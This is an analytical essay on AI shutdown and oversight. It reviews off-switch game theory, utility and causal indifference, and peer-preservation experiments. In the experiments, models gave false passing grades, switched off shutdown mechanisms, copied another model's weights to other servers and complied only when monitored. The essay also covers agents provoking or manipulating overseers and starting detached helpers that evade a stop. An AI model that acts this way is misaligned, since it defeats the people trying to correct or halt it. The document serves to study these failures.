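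Suppose a shutdown is worth 1 to the agent now and loses 10% of its value for each hour of delay. An eight-hour task that ends in shutdown is worth 0.43. Provoking the overseer into shutting the agent down takes one hour and works 80% of the time, so it is worth 0.72 and the agent misbehaves. If the designers delay shutdown by 12 hours after a provocation, misbehaving is worth only 0.20 and the agent does the task. But provocation is again the better choice for any task longer than about 15 hours, so the designers would have to lengthen the delay for longer tasks.

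Trying again is also possible only if the provocation does little damage. Goldstein and Robinson's example is an agent that is supposed to draw cute animals but produces disturbing pictures. An agent with access to a production database could do much worse. They suggest using shutdown-seeking agents mainly to test the development process, then deploying agents with other goals. That would reduce the danger, but the deployed agents would no longer have the tripwire.

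A learned overseer can't solve the problem by never stopping the agent, because it has to stop an agent that is about to do harm. An overseer prone to false stops might be safer here, since the agent could get itself stopped just by looking suspicious.

Developers could also create a mild version of this agent by accident. Goldstein and Robinson cite work that links consistently negative rewards to shutdown-seeking. A coding agent that loses points for every step and gains too few for finishing could learn to prefer stopping early.

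### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026, ICML) tested whether models are lenient towards one another. The researchers gave eight models tasks in which following instructions would lead to another model's shutdown. The models had no instruction to protect the other model, and their only information about it was that it existed and how they had worked with it before.

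*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, describes six tasks. In each, the model under test evaluated another model or managed files that included that model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

| Task | What the instructions required | What counted as protection |
|---|---|---|
| Grade a year of financial results | A grade of C, which triggered shutdown | Giving a higher grade |
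| Score 20 answers against a benchmark | A failing score | Giving a passing score |
| Score answers, with access to the shutdown settings | Leaving the settings alone | Switching shutdown off |
| Score answers and carry out the shutdown, with or without monitoring | The same conduct in both cases | Complying only when monitored |
| Move recent files off a server due to close | Leaving the weights behind, because they were too old | Moving them anyway |
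| Delete files to free space | Deleting the weights | Saving them on another server |

The researchers varied the relationship between the two models. A company record gave the other model a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good history of cooperation, 5.2 for a mixed one, or 2.1 for a bad one. The tested model found this information in a file or in a summary of its own memories, and in some runs its instructions also mentioned it. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, extracted the grades and identified refusals, while the researchers checked the tested model's actions directly to count settings changes and weight copies. The rates of false grades and of complying only when monitored are differences from a baseline, so they shouldn't simply reflect a habit of generous marking.

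All eight models protected the other model in some way, even when it had been uncooperative. They protected cooperative models more often, at rates of up to 99%. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) gives some of the results from an earlier version with seven models. Gemini 3 Flash switched off the shutdown mechanism for a trusted model in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro was the most extreme overall and copied the other model's weights to another server in up to 97% of trials.

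Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused the task openly. It called the shutdown "unethical", asked for an appeals process, and sometimes tried to talk the user out of it. For an overseer, an open refusal is a much better failure than a false passing score, because the company knows it has no verdict and can call in a person.

The presence of another model also made most models more protective of themselves. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when another model was present and 1% when it was alone. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found the same pattern in a separate experiment on four models. Self-preservation rose from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o, and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. Yang's models responded in three ways when asked to make shutdown decisions, one of which was full compliance, so a company may be able to find an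 overseer without this problem.

Better information wouldn't have prevented these results, because a model that raises a failing score has already identified it as failing. It behaves as if ending the other model's run were much worse than it is, which amounts to setting $B$, the cost of a false stop, too high in the stopping rule. If leniency effectively raises $B$ from 1 to 99 when $H$ is 99, the overseer waits until the probability of harm is above 50% instead of 1%. The trust scores suggest that it would wait longest to stop an agent with a good record, the kind a company is most likely to leave running overnight.

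### How far the results carry over

The replication tested five of the eight models and mostly found the same trend, with more protection for more cooperative models. It couldn't confirm the size of the effect. Its text gives 50 runs for each combination of model, task and relationship, but an appendix table gives 100. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got results that differed from their published ones when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with their set-up unchanged.

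Google may have changed the model without announcing it, according to the replication. If so, an overseer that a company rents from a provider could become more lenient without warning. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective, but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less protective.

Critics have questioned what the experiments measure. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports the objection that models may have recognised a simulation and responded to its setup. It also quotes Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute, who thinks it is more robust to say that "models are just doing weird things". Yujin Potter replied that the term "peer-preservation" describes an outcome without claiming a motive.

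That answers the criticism that this treats models like people, but the cause of the leniency still matters for predicting what a deployed overseer would do. Kahn lists several possible explanations from the paper, including role-play and safety training that has made the models' idea of harm too broad. If the models were role-playing in a story about a fictional AI company, an overseer reading ordinary logs might show little leniency, but if safety training has made them reluctant to harm anything, the leniency should appear in real work too.

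One result from the replication fits the second explanation better. The researchers replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, they found no significant difference between the protection given to people and to AI systems. This makes loyalty among AI systems an unlikely explanation, although the replication doesn't establish the cause.

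The wording of a scenario can also change the results a great deal. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind found that earlier cases of models scheming to save themselves came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the goal, and that the behaviour almost disappeared without that emphasis. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, found that resistance depended on how clearly the prompt told the model to allow shutdown. Models were also less likely to obey this instruction in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than in the user's message.

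Potter and colleagues also ran the weight-copying scenarios in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two tools that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the weights. This makes it less likely that the researchers' own test software caused the effect, but the situation was still staged. A rate of 99% in a staged scenario shows that a model can be very lenient under some conditions, but it is little evidence of how often a deployed overseer would meet those conditions.

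An overseer that judges single commands, such as Claude Code's classifier, may rarely face these conditions, because it has no record of past cooperation to consider and no model's survival depends on its verdict. The results apply more directly to an overseer that reviews a whole session and knows that a bad report will end the session.

### What each remedy removes

The table gives a rough assessment of five remedies.

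| Remedy | Shaped evidence | Persuasion | Replacement | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the agent's explanations | Partly removes | Mostly removes | No effect | No effect |
| Keep the overseer and its records out of the agent's reach | Partly removes | No effect | Mostly removes | No effect |
| Use a different model family | Little effect | May reduce | No effect | Doubtful |
| Remove the agent's incentive | Removes the motive | Removes the motive | Removes some motives | No effect |
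| Hide the consequences from the overseer | No effect | No effect | No effect | May reduce |

Hiding the agent's explanations from the overseer, as Claude Code does, can't remove persuasion completely, because the agent also writes the commands and file names. It also discards whatever the agent's reasoning would have revealed. A company could have a second model read the reasoning and allow it to add a stop but never lift one. Even a persuasive agent would then gain nothing by arguing its case, though there would be more false stops.

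Taking the overseer from a different model family than the agent should reduce shared blind spots, and an argument that convinces the agent may be less likely to convince an unrelated model. But this looks like a weak remedy for leniency. All eight of Potter and colleagues' models, from six developers, protected other models, and the models in the replication protected people about as much. If an overseer spares a human employee as readily as an AI system, its leniency probably doesn't depend on being related to the agent.

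Within the Qwen3.5 family, the replication found more protection in smaller models, though the trend wasn't smooth. A company that chose a small overseer to save money might therefore get a more lenient one.

Removing the agent's incentive to affect the verdict would address the cause of most shaping and persuasion. Soares and colleagues try to do this through indifference, balancing the agent's goals so that it gains nothing from changing whether anyone presses the button. Goldstein and Robinson accept that this avoids the manipulation problem in their own proposal, but think the exact balance would be considerably harder to train. Even perfect indifference leaves Armstrong's problem, because an agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button may also not care who is there to press it. A company would therefore still need to secure the overseer.

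Further training may not remove leniency either. The replication tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of training. Its combined rate of protective behaviour hardly changed (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1), but copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while complying only when monitored rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer who measured only weight copying would have thought the training was working. These results come from one small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

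However, a company can read the overseer's reasoning. In 99% of the transcripts where Kimi K2.5 protected another model, its reasoning included an acknowledgment of the conflict with its instructions and a justification. A person or program checking those transcripts could have caught nearly all of these cases, but this check works only while the overseer keeps writing its reasoning down.

The company could also avoid telling the overseer what is at stake. The overseer would estimate the probability of harm from the session's log, without seeing the agent's past record, and ordinary software would compare the estimate with the threshold and order any stop. The overseer would then have less reason to distort its estimate, though it might guess what the estimate was for. The software would also choose between a pause and a full shutdown, and could do so using values that people had assigned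 in advance to the downsides of each. None of these studies tested this arrangement.

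## When an uncertain agent has reason to defer

An overseer would need less protection from its agent if the agent had its own reason to wait for the verdict. One proposal is to give the agent that reason by leaving it unsure what people want. An unsure agent can learn from the verdict and avoid a mistake, whereas an agent that is certain of its goal can only lose by letting someone stop it. If the overnight agent can't tell whether the engineer would mind it using the borrowed token, it has reason to wait for an overseer that can.

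### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this idea into a small formal model. An agent is considering one action. It aims to do what is best for a person, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to them. Call that value $U_a$. The person knows the value and acts as the overseer. The agent moves first and has three options:

- *Act* without asking, which yields $U_a$.
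- *Switch itself off*, which yields 0.
- *Wait*, which means announcing the action and letting the overseer decide. This yields $U_a$ if the overseer allows the action and 0 if the overseer stops it.

Suppose the overseer never errs, and so allows every good action and stops every harmful one. Waiting then yields $U_a$ or 0, whichever is larger. Neither of the other options can beat that, and waiting is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could turn out either way. Its advantage over the next best option is

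$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U_a \mid U_a>0]\,P(U_a>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U_a \mid U_a<0]\,P(U_a<0)\,\}.$$

The first quantity is the benefit the agent would give up by switching off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting.

Suppose using the token is worth +10 if the engineer would approve and −20 if not, and the overnight agent thinks there is a 70% chance of approval. The expected value of using the token is $0.7\times 10-0.3\times 20=1$, switching off is worth 0, and waiting for the engineer's decision is worth $0.7\times 10=7$. If the agent is 99% sure of approval, waiting is still better, but only slightly (9.9 versus 9.7).

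An agent has reason to defer only if the overseer's verdict depends on what the action is worth. If a coin toss decided whether the agent could take an action worth 1, waiting for the toss would be worth only 0.5 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a switch that lightning might trip. An agent has no reason to leave such a switch working, because a random stop carries no information about the action.

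### Waiting for an overseer that makes mistakes

Now suppose that a learned overseer takes the person's place and gives the wrong verdict with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. At 70% confidence, the agent now expects waiting to yield

$$0.7(1-e)\times 10-0.3e\times 20=7-13e,$$

which beats acting as long as $e$ is below 0.46. The table repeats the calculation for more confident agents.

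| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Agent waits if $e$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | $7-13e$ | 0.46 |
| 95% | 8.5 | $9.5-10.5e$ | 0.095 |
| 99% | 9.7 | $9.9-10.1e$ | 0.02 |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | $9.99-10.01e$ | 0.002 |

A confident agent defers only to a very accurate overseer. By deferring, the agent loses a good action whenever the overseer makes a false stop and avoids a bad one whenever the overseer makes a correct stop. The surer the agent is that its action is good, the more false stops and the fewer correct ones it expects. If an overseer errs 5% of the time, an agent that is 95% sure would still defer to it, but an agent that is 99% sure would not.

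*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives a similar example. A digital assistant is 90% sure that its user would like a certain hotel, and its estimate of the booking's value is spread evenly between −10 and 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5, so a 1.2% chance of a misleading answer is enough to make the assistant book without asking. An answer can mislead because the user is lying, self-deceived or bargaining, or because the assistant mishears it.

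Neth also separates deferring from learning. An agent that listens to the overseer's verdict but keeps the right to decide afterwards never expects to lose by listening, but it may then do what it would have done anyway. If the agent is 95% sure and the overseer errs 15% of the time, a stop order lowers the agent's confidence only to 77%. The action is then still worth about 3, so the agent has reason to go ahead despite the order. The thresholds in the table also mark this point, because an agent that wouldn't choose to wait would have reason to ignore a stop order if it were made to wait.

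### Why false stops cost an overseer more deference

Real overseers don't make both kinds of mistake equally often. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the agent's best choice for any belief about the action and any pattern of mistakes by the overseer. It depends on only five numbers: the probability $q$ that the action is good, the average gain $G$ if it is good, the average loss $L$ if it is bad, and the overseer's accuracy in each of the two cases. If $f$ is the rate of false stops and $m$ the rate of missed stops, the agent waits rather than acts when

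$$(1-q)(1-m)L \;>\; q f G.$$

For a confident agent, $q$ is close to 1, so a small increase in false stops outweighs a large improvement in catching harm. The two stages of Anthropic's auto mode classifier illustrate this. The first stage alone has 8.5% false stops, and with gains of 10 and losses of 20, an agent would wait for it only while less than about 96% sure. Adding the second stage lets more harm through but cuts false stops to 0.4%, so an agent would wait for both stages until it was about 99.8% sure. Claude Code's agent doesn't have this choice, because the software sends each command to the classifier first. But an agent that could choose would be more likely to go around a stricter overseer.

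The agent also has to estimate these rates, and it can get them wrong. After seeing an overseer block several harmless commands, an agent might estimate the overseer's error rate at 15% when it is 2%. If the agent is 95% sure that an action is good, it will then act without waiting, although the expected payoff is 8.5 for acting and 9.3 for waiting.

Shared blind spots also reduce the value of waiting. For example, two overseers might each wrongly stop 1% of good actions, but one catches 90% of the bad actions that the agent mistakes for good ones, while the other, from the agent's own model family, catches 20%. If the agent is 95% sure its action is good, waiting for the first overseer adds 0.8 to the value of acting, while waiting for the second adds 0.1.

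Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already considered a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi]-|\mu|\,P(C).$$

Here $\dot\pi$ measures how strongly the overseer's approval responds to the action's value, and $P(C)$ is the chance that the overseer overrules the agent's best guess. Uncertainty raises the first term. The second is what the agent would lose if the overseer overruled it at random. The paper's example of an agent that shouldn't defer is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has no uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler wouldn't know when to switch it off.

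A designer could try to keep an agent deferential by making it less sure than its evidence warrants, but the agent would then do less useful work. If an agent that should be 95% sure behaves as if it were 70% sure, it will defer to an overseer that errs 30% of the time. Deferring yields 6.35 on average, while acting would have yielded 8.5. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that agents produced the most value when their uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the agent had more actions to choose from, which is a concern for coding agents because they have many.

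### Deference fades as the agent learns

In the off-switch game the agent makes one choice, but in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied an agent that receives an order at every step. It infers what the person cares about from all the orders so far, then acts on that estimate, even if the person ordered something else. The researchers proved that an agent with a correct model of the person does at least as well on average as one that follows every order, and strictly better unless the person always gives the best possible order.

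An agent that follows an order gets exactly what the order was worth, so all of that advantage comes from disobeying. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, the agent obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were right. It had more to gain with people who made more mistakes, although it took longer to learn from those people.

Whether an agent defers also depends on how it infers a person's preferences. It can pick the preferences that make the person's orders most likely, without weighing them against what it assumed beforehand. After a single order, those are generally preferences under which the order was correct, so the agent tends to follow it. Milli and colleagues proved that this agent would follow the first order if any agent of this general type would, but their guarantee doesn't cover later orders.

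An overnight agent might therefore defer readily at midnight and much less by five in the morning, after learning from hundreds of verdicts. This does little harm unless the agent has learned the engineer's preferences wrongly, in which case it will be most confident in its mistake at the end of the night, when it has more work in progress to damage.

### Fully updated deference

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have objected that uncertainty gives an agent only a temporary reason to defer. An uncertain agent values its overseer as a source of information. Once it has learned everything it can from people, it is "fully updated" and no longer has that reason. If it can foresee that point, it has reason to avoid shutdown in the meantime. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and prints an exchange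 between Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper.

This could happen in the earlier example, where the agent is 70% sure that it may use the token and its overseer errs 10% of the time. If the overseer orders a full shutdown, the agent's confidence falls to about 21%, so it no longer has reason to use the token. But shutting down is worth 0, while staying on to find out what the engineer wants is worth about 2.1, because there is still a 21% chance that using the token would yield 10. Unless investigating reduces the payoff by more than that, the agent's best option is to drop the action and refuse the shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the overseer's verdict is the only source of information in their game, and that an agent with other sources might disable its switch, learn from those, and then decide.

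Refusing shutdown in order to learn would be fairly harmless if the agent went on to learn the right thing, but MIRI worries that it won't. In Astral Codex Ten's illustration, an AI has wrongly concluded that people want a universe full of paperclips and is unsure only about their favourite colour. It asks, hears "red", and makes red paperclips, because it never doubted that people wanted paperclips.

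Russell replied that an agent could reach such a conclusion only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero, which they should never do. He also argued that "keep observing" is itself an action, and the agent would submit it to the overseer unless observing was certain to be harmless. Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops investigating when more evidence isn't worth the effort of gathering it, which can happen well before the agent is certain. He expects any learning rule people can currently write down to settle on something far from what they value.

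According to the post, the off-switch argument depends mainly on whether the agent can end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. If it can't, the argument mostly holds, because an agent that has learned people's preferences correctly does little harm by acting on them. But an omission or a small programming error is enough to produce such a model, even if the agent's prior isn't outlandish.

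### When the agent's model leaves something out

An agent might be able to lengthen logs, shorten them or leave them alone, but model only how much detail its user wants in them. In this model, a user who likes detail wants longer logs and a user who dislikes it wants shorter ones, so leaving them alone is never the best choice for anyone with a preference. If the overseer orders the agent to leave the logs alone because an auditor needs them unchanged, the agent can only interpret the order as a mistake. This example adapts one by Milli and colleagues, who show that such an agent won't follow even the first order if nothing in its model could make that order the best choice.

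More generally, they found that an agent obeys less than it should when its model lacks something people care about, and obeys more when the model includes irrelevant factors. A developer who isn't sure what to include should therefore err on the side of including more, though nobody can list everything that might matter to a company overnight.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) shows how a single error can remove deference altogether. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an agent serves a person's preferences while learning what they are. The agent in Carey's example chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 for half of users and −50 for the other half. A correctly programmed agent learns from the person's orders which kind of user it has. But in 10% of cases a programmer has reversed a sign, and the agent calculates that the risky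 option is worth either 2 or 54, which is more than the safe option in both cases.

The faulty agent is still unsure which kind of user it has, but 2 and 54 are both greater than 1, so the answer no longer affects its choice and no order can change it. In the 5% of cases where the agent is faulty and the user is the kind who gets hurt, the user loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. That outweighs any gain from the other cases, since no outcome is worth more than 2. Carey then adds a chance to order a shutdown after the agent has started on the risky option, and tries several ways of making the agent obey.

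| Arrangement | What the faulty agent does | Average result for people |
|---|---|---|
| The agent weighs the shutdown order like any other evidence | Ignores the order | Negative |
| The code forces the agent to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Forced to obey, but it can take a detour that avoids the order | Takes the detour | Negative |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a correct agent | 0 |
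| The same, with a reward equal to what it would otherwise have earned; the detour costs 0.01 | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| The same reward, but the detour gains 0.01 | Takes the detour | Negative |

In the third arrangement, the agent takes the detour because it allows for a small chance, below 1%, that the person gives a random order. Any chance of an unwanted stop is enough reason to avoid the place where the order could arrive. The detour's value differs by 0.02 between the last two rows, and that difference determines whether people can stop the agent. An agent might gain that much by using the memory reserved for its shutdown program for something else.

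Milli and colleagues suggested that an agent test whether its model is faulty by following orders for an initial period and then checking how well the model would have predicted them. If the predictions were poor, the agent obeys from then on. Carey describes an agent that would pass this test and still do harm, because it can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. For example, a coding agent might treat "archive" and "delete" as the same operation. It sees the engineer order this operation every time, predicts the orders perfectly, and then starts deleting the files itself.

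The original theorems still hold under their assumption that the agent's model is correct. Carey objects that people need a stop button most when other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on the designers having built the rest of the agent correctly. Carey would rather rely on one small piece of code that people can verify.

### Agents that might not value the verdict

Even an agent with the right model can decline to wait for a verdict. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Neth points out that the theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real agent would have to approximate it. An agent that knows it might misinterpret a verdict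 can have good reason not to ask for one.

Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcome can avoid information too, because evidence might mislead them. In the token example, an extremely cautious agent could switch itself off rather than wait, since waiting leaves a small chance that the overseer wrongly approves and the agent loses 20. The only harm then is the lost work. But if wrongly stopping the agent would do more damage than its action could, as it might during an urgent repair, the same caution could lead the agent to act without asking.

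It is unclear how far these results apply to current coding agents. Neth grants that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility, but assumes for the analysis that it makes sense to describe agents this way. The same doubt applies to the case for deference. In an exchange published on Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky argued that developers don't know how to give a deep-learning system this sort of uncertainty about its goal. Russell answered that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people can program directly. The game describes an agent that someone might build, and an existing agent that waits for approval may do so for different reasons, such as training to follow instructions.

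### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game also assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption and find that an agent may have reason not to wait for the overseer's decision, even if the overseer reasons perfectly and shares the agent's goals.

In their example, a person asks an agent to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The agent writes code that suits either the old version (legacy code) or the new one (modern code), again with equal probability, and only the agent knows which. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

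| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the person has to decide without knowing what the code is. On version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so the person stops it. On version 2.0, running it is worth +2 on average, so the person allows it. Averaged over both versions, always waiting is worth 1.

The agent can do better by running legacy code immediately and waiting for the person's decision only when the code is modern. Legacy code is worth +1 on average. With modern code, the person stops the agent on version 1.0 and allows it to proceed on version 2.0, which averages 2.5. The overall average is 1.75, and Garber and colleagues prove that no other pair of strategies for the agent and the person does better. Running legacy code without asking also makes the agent's requests more informative, because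 a person who knows the agent's strategy can tell that any code it asks about is modern.

Here the best remedy is for the agent to say which code it has written. The person could then decide correctly in all four cases, for an average result of 2, and the agent could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove that, with full disclosure, the agent can always wait. A partial remedy can make the agent wait less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent always waits if the person can see only the first digit of the version number. If the person sees the whole number, the average result rises from 1 to 4/3, but the agent waits for only one of its two kinds of code.

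The result about redundant information may matter more for learned overseers. An ideal agent never needs to wait for an overseer that knows nothing relevant beyond what the agent already knows. Claude Code's classifier, for example, reads only material that the agent has already seen. Such an overseer can still give an ideal agent new information if it learned about human judgements that the agent's training left out, or if it has its own evidence, such as the result of a trial run. A real agent makes mistakes with the information it has, so it can gain from a second reading of the same log.

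Garber and colleagues also consider an overseer that ignores the fact that the agent chose to ask. Many learned overseers probably work this way, since they judge each command on its contents. Giving such an overseer more information can make the results worse, and the agent may then serve people better by showing it less. An agent that shares its overseer's goals would therefore have reason to hide evidence, even though doing so is usually a sign of bad intent.

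### What if the agent really does know better?

Some of this criticism targets a claim the game's inventors didn't make. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left misspecification to future work and warned that an agent overconfident about its goal will be difficult to correct. Milli and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the off-switch paper, want agents eventually to decide for themselves when to obey, but say it is critical that agents err on the side of obedience until the agents' models are reliable.

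Disobedience can also do good. Milli and colleagues give the example of a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual control, and the agent in the file-deletion game gets better results for its user by not always asking. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a machine that always does what people ask is not useful and may be unsafe, but that operators should not accept a refusal when the machine is wrong.

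This defence works only if the agent's confidence is justified. If an overseer errs 5% of the time and an agent is 99% sure its action is good, the agent acts without waiting, according to the table. If that confidence is justified, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting about 9.4, so people gain about 0.3 when the agent doesn't wait. If such actions are in fact good only 70% of the time, acting is worth 1 and waiting 6.35, so people lose 5.35. For the gains to offset the losses, the agent's confidence would have to be justified in about 95% of such cases.

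An agent that bypasses a good overseer gains little, because false stops are rare, and loses a lot, because it also avoids the correct stops. Independence is worth much more when the overseer is poor, such as a toddler. For a company, this is mostly a reason to improve the overseer.

The agent can't tell from its own estimates which situation it is in, because it calculates a gain of 0.3 every time it acts without waiting, whether or not its confidence is justified. Neth points out that designers turned to uncertainty because they couldn't specify the right goal. But once verdicts can mislead, the agent's deference depends on its prior beliefs about what people want, which are presumably just as hard to specify. Neth adds that failures to defer needn't be rare, since people give misleading signals quite often, and that a single failure could do permanent damage.

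People outside the agent can check its confidence by comparing its estimates with what happened. A company could investigate a sample of the actions its agent rated 99% safe and count how many did harm. Distinguishing a true safety rate of 99% from one of 97% would take several hundred investigated actions. That is feasible for everyday commands but much harder for actions the agent rarely takes, such as restructuring a production database. No record of past actions would cover a situation the agent has never faced.

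## Designing an agent that accepts a stop without weighing the overseer's accuracy

An agent that defers out of uncertainty has reason to ignore its overseer once it trusts its own estimate more than the overseer's. A learned overseer will make mistakes, so a company might prefer an agent that accepts a stop without estimating how accurate the overseer is. Researchers have proposed several ways to build such an agent. All aim to make a stop order effective, but most do little to ensure that the overseer gives the right order.

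### Compensating the agent for a stop

*Utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, adjusts the agent's score so that it loses nothing when the overseer stops it. Let $V_N$ be the agent's score for its normal task and $V_S$ its score for how it responds to a stop order. As before, $R=0$ is an order to stop and $R=1$ lets the agent continue. After a stop order, the agent receives $V_S$ plus a compensating reward:

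$$C=\mathbb{E}[V_N\mid R=1]-\mathbb{E}[V_S\mid R=0].$$

If $p$ is the probability of a stop order, the agent's expected total is

$$(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[V_N\mid R=1]+p\,\big(\mathbb{E}[V_S\mid R=0]+C\big)=\mathbb{E}[V_N\mid R=1].$$

The probability $p$ drops out, so the agent gains nothing by making a stop more or less likely. Suppose the overnight agent's work is worth 10, shutting down is worth 0, and the chance of a stop is 40%. The agent could hide a suspicious command, which reduces the value of its work to 9 but cuts the chance of a stop to 10%. Hiding the command raises its expected score from 6 to 8.1 without compensation, but lowers it from 10 to 9 with compensation.

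Carey and Everitt prove that a utility-indifferent agent obeys the stop orders it actually receives and does no net harm, provided that the penalty for staying on is large enough and four conditions hold:

1. If the agent pursues its task as though no stop could come, the overseer remains vigilant.
2. Whatever the agent does first in pursuit of the task, it can still shut down afterwards.
3. Both orders always have some chance of arriving.
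4. Shutting down does no net harm on average.

The second condition can fail when an agent starts helper programs. Suppose the overnight agent can start either a helper that the shutdown controller can stop or a detached one that nobody can stop. Connecting a helper to the controller takes time, which lowers the value of the night's work from 10 to 9. If anything is still running after a stop order, the agent loses 100.

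| | Helper the controller can stop | Detached helper |
|---|---|---|
| Task score if the agent continues | 9 | 10 |
| Score after a stop order, before compensation | 0 | −100 |
| Compensation | 9 | 110 |
| Total under utility indifference | 9 | 10 |
| Total under causal indifference | 9 | −90 |

The compensation grows until it cancels the penalty, so the utility-indifferent agent starts the detached helper. When the overseer orders a stop, the agent shuts down, but its helper keeps editing the database.

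*Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, fixes this by dropping the compensation. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[V_N\mid \mathrm{do}(R=1)]+\mathbb{E}[V_S\mid \mathrm{do}(R=0)].$$

The agent plans for both orders as though someone outside had set them, and ignores any influence its actions have on which one it receives. A detached helper now lowers its payoff by 100, so it chooses the helper that the controller can stop.

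The change also removes a reason for the agent to influence which runs the overseer stops. Suppose the night's work is worth 10 half the time and 2 the other half. Under utility indifference, the agent averages only over the runs that continue, so if it could get itself stopped on every bad night, it would raise its average from 6 to 10. Under causal indifference, the average includes every night, so it would stay at 6.

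For causal indifference, Carey and Everitt require only that some obedient policy exists and that the best-scoring policy is cautious and leaves the overseer vigilant. The agent then obeys even orders that never come up in normal operation.

Both sets of conditions assume the overseer stays vigilant, but neither method gives the agent a reason to preserve that vigilance. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, manipulating a person directly raises the agent's task score, and a manipulated person sometimes fails to request a stop they need. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the person and then obey. The person loses 4 from each missed stop and averages −1/4, whereas shutting down would have given 0.

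These agents leave the overseer uninformed as a side effect, without manipulating anyone to avoid a stop. A coding agent could do the same for a more innocent reason. If writing a clear log takes ten minutes, an agent indifferent to the overseer's accuracy has reason to skip it, so the overseer must gather its own evidence.

### Agents that don't compare long runs with short ones

Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. It chooses at random between a short run and a long one, no matter how much either is improved. He prefers this to an agent that values stopping and continuing exactly equally, because any small improvement to one option would make that agent favor it. When Thornley's agent doesn't know how long it will run, it gives each possible length a fixed weight, as though nothing it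 did could change its chance of being shut down.

Suppose an agent can score 3 in a short run and 10 in a long one, and each is equally likely. Disabling the overseer guarantees a long run but lowers the score by 1. An ordinary agent expects 6.5 if it leaves the overseer alone and 9 if it disables it, so it disables the overseer. Thornley's agent gives the two run lengths equal weight whichever it chooses, so it compares 6.5 with 5.5 and leaves the overseer alone. It would do the same with any fixed weights, because disabling the overseer lowers the score by 1 at both lengths.

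The argument holds even if the agent's only aim is to make paperclips, so developers don't have to give it good goals first. The argument also holds when the overseer is inaccurate, because the agent has no more reason to resist a mistaken shutdown than a correct one.

The best-known objection concerns performance. Thorstad discusses experiments by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins on small grids where pressing a button lengthened the game. The agents learned to vary the length of their games and collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length. But the usefulness score used to judge them ignores the benefit of choosing a longer game. If a short game offers one coin and a long game ten, an agent that picks between them at random averages 5.5 coins, while one that always picks the long game gets 10. Both score 100% for usefulness because each collects every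 coin available in the game it plays.

Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise this gap. The gap would matter less for an overnight agent if the company set the agent's hours. But if the agent could choose when to finish, it might stop at two in the morning with the work half done.

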